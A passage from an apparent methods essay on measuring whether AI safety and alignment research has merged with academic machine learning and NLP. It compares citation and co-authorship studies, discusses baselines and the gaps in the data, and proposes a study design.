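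The same paper can also show one kind of contact without the other. If a FAccT researcher and a DeepMind researcher write a technical paper on robustness that discusses neither field, they add a tie that may cross between the groups in a co-authorship network, but the paper counts as disengaged. If a lone safety researcher writes an essay on what the field could learn from work on fairness, it counts as critical bridging but adds no ties. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to study shared problems and left relations between the communities to sociologists and anthropologists, so they did not examine who wrote the 59 bridging papers in their study. Matching those names to the co-authorship network would show whether people who argue for cooperation between safety and ethics also co-author papers across the two fields.

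## What these measures can and cannot detect

Two groups that look separate may be separate, or the measure may miss the contact between them. The main studies of AI safety and its neighbouring fields used different sets of papers, defined safety differently and measured different kinds of connection, so each misses different things.

| Study | Corpus | Years | What counted as safety | Type of tie | Null model | Change over time |
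|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,138 forum posts, 707 arXiv papers | to 2022 | Papers chosen by hand from a bibliography | None (similar wording) | None | Output only |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers in eight clusters | to 2020 | At least 40% of a cluster relevant | Citation | Only in forming the clusters | Output only |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | 55,794 conference papers | 2019–2026 | A language model's reading of abstracts | None (links to organisations) | None | Output and share |
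| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 conference papers | 2020–2025 | Two readings by language models | None | None | Output and share |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 185,384 papers around ACL and EMNLP | 2018–2023 | Not defined (subject is interpretability) | Citation | None | Not between communities |
| Thieser and her colleague | 200 papers, 1,815 authors | 2015–2025 | The field's canon, chosen by hand | Co-authorship | Assortativity coefficient only | No |
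| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers out of 102,329 | 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | Co-authorship | Shuffled labels, rewired ties | Output only |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers | to 2025 | A review, and the sites of safety organisations | Discussing the other field | None | Wording only |

Only Roytburg and Miller compared the ties between two research communities with those in randomised networks, and the communities they studied were safety and ethics. None of the eight studies shows whether ties between communities became more common after 2022.

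### How the definition changes the size of the field

For the years 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 pure safety papers, and Silva and Oduro counted 2,182. The Tracker's 2,328 papers cover two more years, and only 1,320 of them date from 2020 to 2025. (Roytburg and Miller's network also contains 2,328 mixed authors, but that is a coincidence.)

For those six years, safety papers made up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's and 3.2% of the Tracker's. These shares are similar, but the collections differ much more. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials, so about 52,600 of their papers, or 51%, came from NLP conferences. Silva and Oduro took only main-track papers, and 21.1% of those came from NLP conferences. They also accepted only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety research, so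 the same person could easily count as a safety researcher in one study and not in the other.

The range widens if the definition of the field varies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a broad definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with a tendency among safety researchers to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the broad definition, all 6,442 of Roytburg and Miller's papers are safety papers, and the boundary they measured disappears. Under a narrow definition that includes only work on dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biological risk, the Tracker contains 101 safety papers in eight years.

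The word "alignment" is also hard to define. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three conceptions of it and recommends that conferences give the subareas separate submission tracks. This would also help anyone counting papers, because authors would label their own work, though they might choose the track with the most lenient reviewers.

### Why authors cite

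Three academic papers could cite OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper for different reasons. One team might have trained its model with the method, another might have mentioned the paper in its introduction because reviewers expect to see it, and a third might have argued that the method teaches models to flatter their users. A citation network represents all three citations the same way.

Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, tried to isolate the citations that matter most. They gave a language model the text of papers from five fields and asked it to identify each paper's sources, the works that supplied a key idea or method without which the paper would not have been possible. The model kept roughly 15% to 25% of citations. For NLP, it kept 4,515 of 22,711 with one prompt and 4,786 with a similar one.

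The two prompts agreed much better on how many references were sources than on which ones. For NLP papers, the average overlap (the number of references on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.30. Two lists of five references with that overlap would have only about two in common. The method could therefore give a rough estimate of how many references are sources, but it is not reliable for any particular citation.

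Jeong and colleagues found that the most-cited papers were mostly the same whether they counted all citations or only sources, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 for NLP. They conclude that ordinary citation counts reliably show relative impact. Their result doesn't settle whether ordinary counts reliably measure citation between two communities, since a larger share of citations to outsiders than to colleagues may be made out of courtesy. Suppose academics make 10,000 citations, 400 of them (4%) to alignment papers and the rest to other academics. If 20% of the citations to academics are to sources, but only 10% of the citations to alignment papers are, then academic sources receive 1,920 citations and alignment sources receive 40. Alignment's share of citations to sources is about 2%, half its share of all citations.

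In all five fields, filtering for sources also made the citation network divide less strongly into communities. Networks thinned at random divided even less strongly than those the model had filtered, so part of the effect comes from having fewer citations. Anyone who used this method on alignment and academic papers would need to compare the filtered network with randomly thinned networks of the same size. Otherwise, a loss of data could be mistaken for the two communities moving closer together.

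Jeong and colleagues' definition of a source covers both papers that a study uses and papers that it criticises, since a rebuttal would not have been possible without the paper it rebuts. This may not matter much for the question of merging, because people in one community criticise each other all the time. A critic has also usually read the paper, so a hostile citation is stronger evidence of contact than a courtesy citation.

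Testing someone else's result is even stronger evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that do runs up to 27.8%, and one person did all the coding. The measure also misses replications done after a paper appears, since the paper can hardly cite them. Searching later academic papers for tests of alignment researchers' results would be more informative.

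Some citations are mistaken. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* cites Roytburg and Miller for high "citation homophily" among safety and ethics researchers, but they measured co-authorship. They decided against using citations, which they considered noisy and complicated by having a direction. The noise is a fair objection, but the direction of citations is useful for judging whether two groups have merged.

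### Contact that leaves no tie

Forum posts are the largest gap in the conference data. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If an NLP professor explains a flaw in an experiment in the comments on an Alignment Forum post, and the author reruns everything, the two have worked together more closely than many co-authors, but no co-authorship network will show it. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which describes a planned peer-reviewed journal, says that universities generally don't reward experts for such informal reviewing, and that only the most popular posts reliably get it.

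Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because many authors post a preprint and then publish the same paper at a conference, so it would be counted twice. Matching titles and authors would mostly remove these duplicates. Their more serious objection is that nobody can search all preprints by hand, so an analyst would probably collect them by following links from known safety papers, and a collection built that way is connected from the start. The LessWrong collection has this problem. Its roughly 8,000 papers were included because each cites at least three known safety papers, so we can't use it to test whether safety papers cite each other.

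Citation and co-authorship data omit company research to varying degrees. Anthropic's reports on transformers gave NLP researchers the term "induction heads", but the company published them on its own website rather than in proceedings. Other work is never published. For example, a professor might spend a sabbatical helping a company test its models and write up the results in an internal memo. In the co-authorship network, the professor would appear to have paused research that year.

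Co-authorship networks record supervision more reliably in some disciplines than in others. Machine learning professors normally put their names on their students' papers, while supervisors in mathematics and philosophy often don't. Alignment research recruits from all three fields, and its theoretical side in particular has inherited some habits from mathematics and philosophy. A philosopher and a computer scientist could each supervise five students on alignment, and only the computer scientist would appear to have any collaborators. Conversation leaves even less of a record. If a Google DeepMind researcher suggests the decisive experiment to a doctoral student at a conference dinner, the student may thank her in the acknowledgements, but may also forget.

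Acknowledgements would recover some of these contacts, but analysts have mostly used them to study funding. Gnewuch and Ruas used them to identify a paper's funders, and the Tracker's compilers used them to detect safety organisations and fellowships. The Tracker's program searches only the first part of the acknowledgements, so it can miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. Analysts could fairly easily build a network of who thanks whom from the same text, but they would need to treat it as cautiously as citations, since people also thank famous colleagues for brief conversations.

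Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with a single paper because they feared that the network would otherwise be too sparse and that the results would depend on how many one-paper authors each side had. Both concerns are reasonable, but the rule removed 16,126 of 20,690 authors, including 8,401 of the 9,634 pure safety authors, or 87%. An NLP professor who wrote her first safety paper in 2024 with two alignment researchers is the kind of author we most want to know about, but the network excludes her unless she has another paper in the collection. The rule also changed the mix of authors, since only 9% of those dropped were mixed, compared with 51% of those who stayed.

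Database errors range from harmless to misleading. Roytburg and Miller could not find abstracts for 1,121 papers from the machine learning, ethics and security conferences, including 801 from NeurIPS. Papers without abstracts are less likely to match a keyword. If 2.8% of the NeurIPS papers were about safety, the loss is about 22 papers, which hardly matters in a collection of 2,874. Incomplete years matter more. Their count of safety and ethics papers falls 32%, from 1,871 in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025, but they collected the data before the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were available. A reader who missed that note would conclude that interest had fallen sharply in a year when, by the Tracker's count, safety papers doubled.

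### What fieldwork adds

Shazeda Ahmed began researching the AI safety community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. They interviewed alignment researchers about what their work consists of and how they know whether they are making progress. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes two projects, one on the "epistemic culture" of AI safety (how its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe) and one on the working practices of people in alignment. The first project examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A study of citations or co-authorship covers only the papers.

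Ahmed and her colleagues argue that a different set of groups has merged. In their view, the communities around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) have become one AI safety community with common values and methods. A co-authorship network would have trouble detecting this, because much of what those groups share is reading, funding and career advice, and many members write alone on the forums.

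In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed describes how people became alignment researchers. They studied computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, then read the blogs and a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Student groups led to fellowships and boot camps, and some people went from there to AI companies. This process is over by the time someone writes a first paper, so citation and co-authorship networks show only its result.

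Ahmed also says that philanthropies close to the community funded universities indirectly, by helping create grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much university research. A professor with such a grant might thank only the foundation, so the Tracker would show no link to a safety organisation even though alignment funders had helped pay for the work.

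Her interviews raise a problem for any method of labelling people. Some people she met wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. An analyst who sorted people by publications would classify them one way, an analyst who used a survey would classify them another, and neither would be obviously wrong.

The fieldwork interviews can't establish how common a belief or a career path is, and Ahmed is a critic of the community who considers much of its work speculative and overfunded. Her team also studied people who had joined the community. She recalls that it was at the edges of academic conversations when she encountered it as a graduate student at Berkeley, and she says that academic computer scientists took part but were not the mainstream. This is useful testimony about the years before ChatGPT, but it comes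 from one person at one university. Interviews with NLP and reinforcement learning researchers who started to work on safety after 2022 would be more direct evidence of whether the fields merged, but nobody seems to have published any.

### How growth distorts a trend

When one group grows quickly, contact with it rises even if nobody changes their habits, so a rise in cross-citation does not by itself show a merger. Suppose safety papers rise from 1% to 8% of the literature, and the share of academics' references that go to them rises from 1% to 4%. That share has quadrupled, but it would have reached 8% if academics had picked papers at random. The observed-to-expected ratio has therefore fallen from 1.0 to 0.5, which means academics now cite safety papers half as often as random choice would predict.

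A growing group can look more insular even if its members' preferences for collaborators don't change. If alignment researchers hold 1% of the tie ends in a co-authorship network, random mixing would put 99% of their ties with outsiders. If their share grows to 8%, that figure falls to 92%.

The ratio depends on which papers we count as available to cite. Researchers can't cite papers that don't exist yet, and in a young field most papers are recent. According to the Tracker, safety papers were 8.3% of the papers that ICML and ICLR accepted in 2026, but only 3.0% of everything the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2025. If academics who published in 2026 gave 4% of their references to safety papers, counting only references to these conferences, that share would be above the 2019 to 2025 figure but less than half the 2026 figure.

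| Papers assumed available to cite | Safety share | Ratio if 4% of references go to safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in 2026 | 8.3% | 0.48 |
| Accepted 2023–2025 | 4.4% | 0.91 |
| Accepted 2019–2025 | 3.0% | 1.32 |

The same citations can suggest that academics neglect safety papers or favour them, depending on the baseline. The first row's baseline is wrong for most references, because few papers cite work from their own year. The other two rows are both defensible, and the right figure depends on how quickly a field stops citing old papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers favour recent work more than other papers do, so this also varies between groups. An analyst should therefore compare each reference with a random paper of the same age, separately for each group.

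*How Does Research Evolve?* measures its 573,126 citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision papers in two ways, as citations per citing paper and as the ratio of observed to expected citations. The first can rise simply because reference lists get longer. If the average list grew from 30 to 60 works with the same mix of fields, cross-field citations per paper would double. The ratio avoids this problem, but its baseline assumes that authors choose uniformly among the papers, regardless of age.

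A field's self-citation ratio can also fall because the field grows, even if the field becomes no more open to others. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that subfields came to cite themselves less strongly over time, with the ratio for the subfield it labels AI falling from 2.0 to 0.4. It interprets this as growing openness. But the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the field's share of the literature, so a field that grows from 10% to 50% sees its ceiling fall from 10 to 2. Growth alone can't push the ratio below 1, though, so a value of 0.4 needs another explanation. The same subfield's ratios with the others mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If the baseline covered only citations among the five subfields, the ratios could not all be below 1, because their weighted average would be 1. Many citations probably went to papers outside the five, and a study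 of alignment papers that cite philosophy, economics or forum posts would face the same problem.

### A study that could answer the question

Existing records would be enough for a study of whether alignment and academic researchers moved closer together after 2022.

The analysis would start by assigning researchers to fixed groups. Anyone who had written several research posts on the Alignment Forum, worked at an alignment organisation or completed an alignment fellowship by the end of 2021 would count as an alignment researcher. Anyone with at least two papers at the main machine learning or NLP conferences by then, and none of these links, would count as an academic. People with both kinds of record, perhaps including Pieter Abbeel or Dan Hendrycks, would form a small third group, and the analyst would report the results with and without them. Each person's label would stay the same even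 if they changed jobs. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 25% of AI researchers at five top-ranked research institutions go on to industry, so labels based on current employers would change from year to year.

These labels come from records up to 2021, so later collaborations can't affect them and would not cause the circular labelling found in the safety and ethics network. Circular labelling would still arise in the earlier years, which the study needs as a baseline. For those years, the analyst should label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together, and report how many pairs have no other papers.

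The next step is to calculate a co-authorship ratio for each year from 2018 to 2026. The null model would shuffle authors among papers at the same conference in the same year, keeping every team's size. That removes the separation caused by some people publishing in NLP and others in machine learning. Long author lists need a lower weight per tie because the alignment group is small. Suppose its members have 1,200 tie ends in a year, 3% of the total. About 116 of their ties would lead to academics at a ratio of 0.10, and about 151 at 0.13. If every tie counted as 1, a single paper by one alignment researcher and 35 academics would account for the whole difference. The analyst should also resample whole papers to see how much the ratio depends on a few of them.

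For citations, the study would calculate two ratios a year, one for academics citing alignment work and one for alignment researchers citing academic work, with age-matched baselines. Two people would then read a random sample of the citing sentences and mark each citation as use, courtesy or criticism. With 400 citations between the groups, the margin of error on the share in any category would be at most about 5 percentage points. The sample should also include the same number of citations within each group, to show whether courtesy is more common between groups than inside them. Navaie's registered plan for a larger study, which specifies a stratified sample, two coders and published coding rules, would be a good template.

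Forum posts would count as papers, and their links as references. A post and a paper that report the same work would count once, under the earlier date. Comments could form a separate network, since publications don't record contact such as an academic's long technical comment on a post. Most comments are much less substantial, so they shouldn't be mixed with co-authorship.

The alignment ratios would mean little without comparisons. Judging by the citation rates in *How Does Research Evolve?*, computer vision and machine learning could serve as a closely connected pair, and NLP and machine learning as a more distant one. Because these are all large fields, the study would also need a small subject that grew quickly after 2022, such as retrieval systems for language models, to control for the general expansion of AI research.

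Some of the material needed to measure whether the fields have merged already exists. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so anyone could recalculate their homophily figure for each year, though only for safety and ethics. Kirchner and colleagues collected forum posts and alignment papers up to early 2022, which would supply many of the labels. The Tracker's compilers suggest extending their data to preprints and forum posts, and checking whether papers linked to safety organisations cite papers without such links. That would come closer than any existing work to measuring the boundary between alignment and academic research.

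### What each outcome would look like

The fixed groups leave out everyone who started after 2021, and by 2026 these newcomers probably write most of the safety papers. The study therefore has to track them separately, recording whether their co-authors and references come from the old alignment group, the old academic group, both or neither.

| Measure, 2018–2021 compared with 2024–2026 | Merger | Entry of new authors | Continued separation |
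|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship ratio between the fixed groups | Rises towards that of the comparison pairs | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Citation ratios between the fixed groups | Rise in both directions | Change little | Stay low in both directions |
| Newcomers' co-authors | Come from both groups | Mostly academics and other newcomers | One group or the other, rarely both |
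| Newcomers' references | Go to both groups | Include alignment work, with few citations back | Stay mostly on their own side |
| Number of safety papers | May rise or not | Rises | May rise on both sides |

A higher co-authorship ratio would not be enough to show that the fields had merged. If the ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.35 and the closest comparison pair stood at 0.40, alignment research would have become an ordinary neighbouring field of academic machine learning. But if removing the ten people with the most ties between the groups lowered the ratio to 0.12, most of the rise would be due to those ten people rather than to broad collaboration between the fields. Repeating the removal in the comparison pairs would show how much dependence on a few people is normal.

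The table's last row is there because the number of safety papers could rise under all three outcomes, so it can't distinguish them. That number is also the one trend researchers have already measured well.

Data on the fixed groups cannot distinguish the entry of new authors from continued separation, because established researchers would keep to themselves in both cases. The newcomers' collaborations and citations would distinguish them. If doctoral students who began in 2023 learned about alignment from its papers but worked only with their professors, the subject would have spread without the two groups working together. If alignment fellows and university students wrote about the same models without citing each other, two separate safety literatures would have developed.

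Comparing the fixed groups would also not detect a slower merger, in which established researchers on each side never work together but their students work with both sides. The ratio between the old groups would stay flat, and only the newcomers' ratios would rise. In data ending in 2024, this could easily look like separation, because doctoral students who started after ChatGPT's release would have published little by then.
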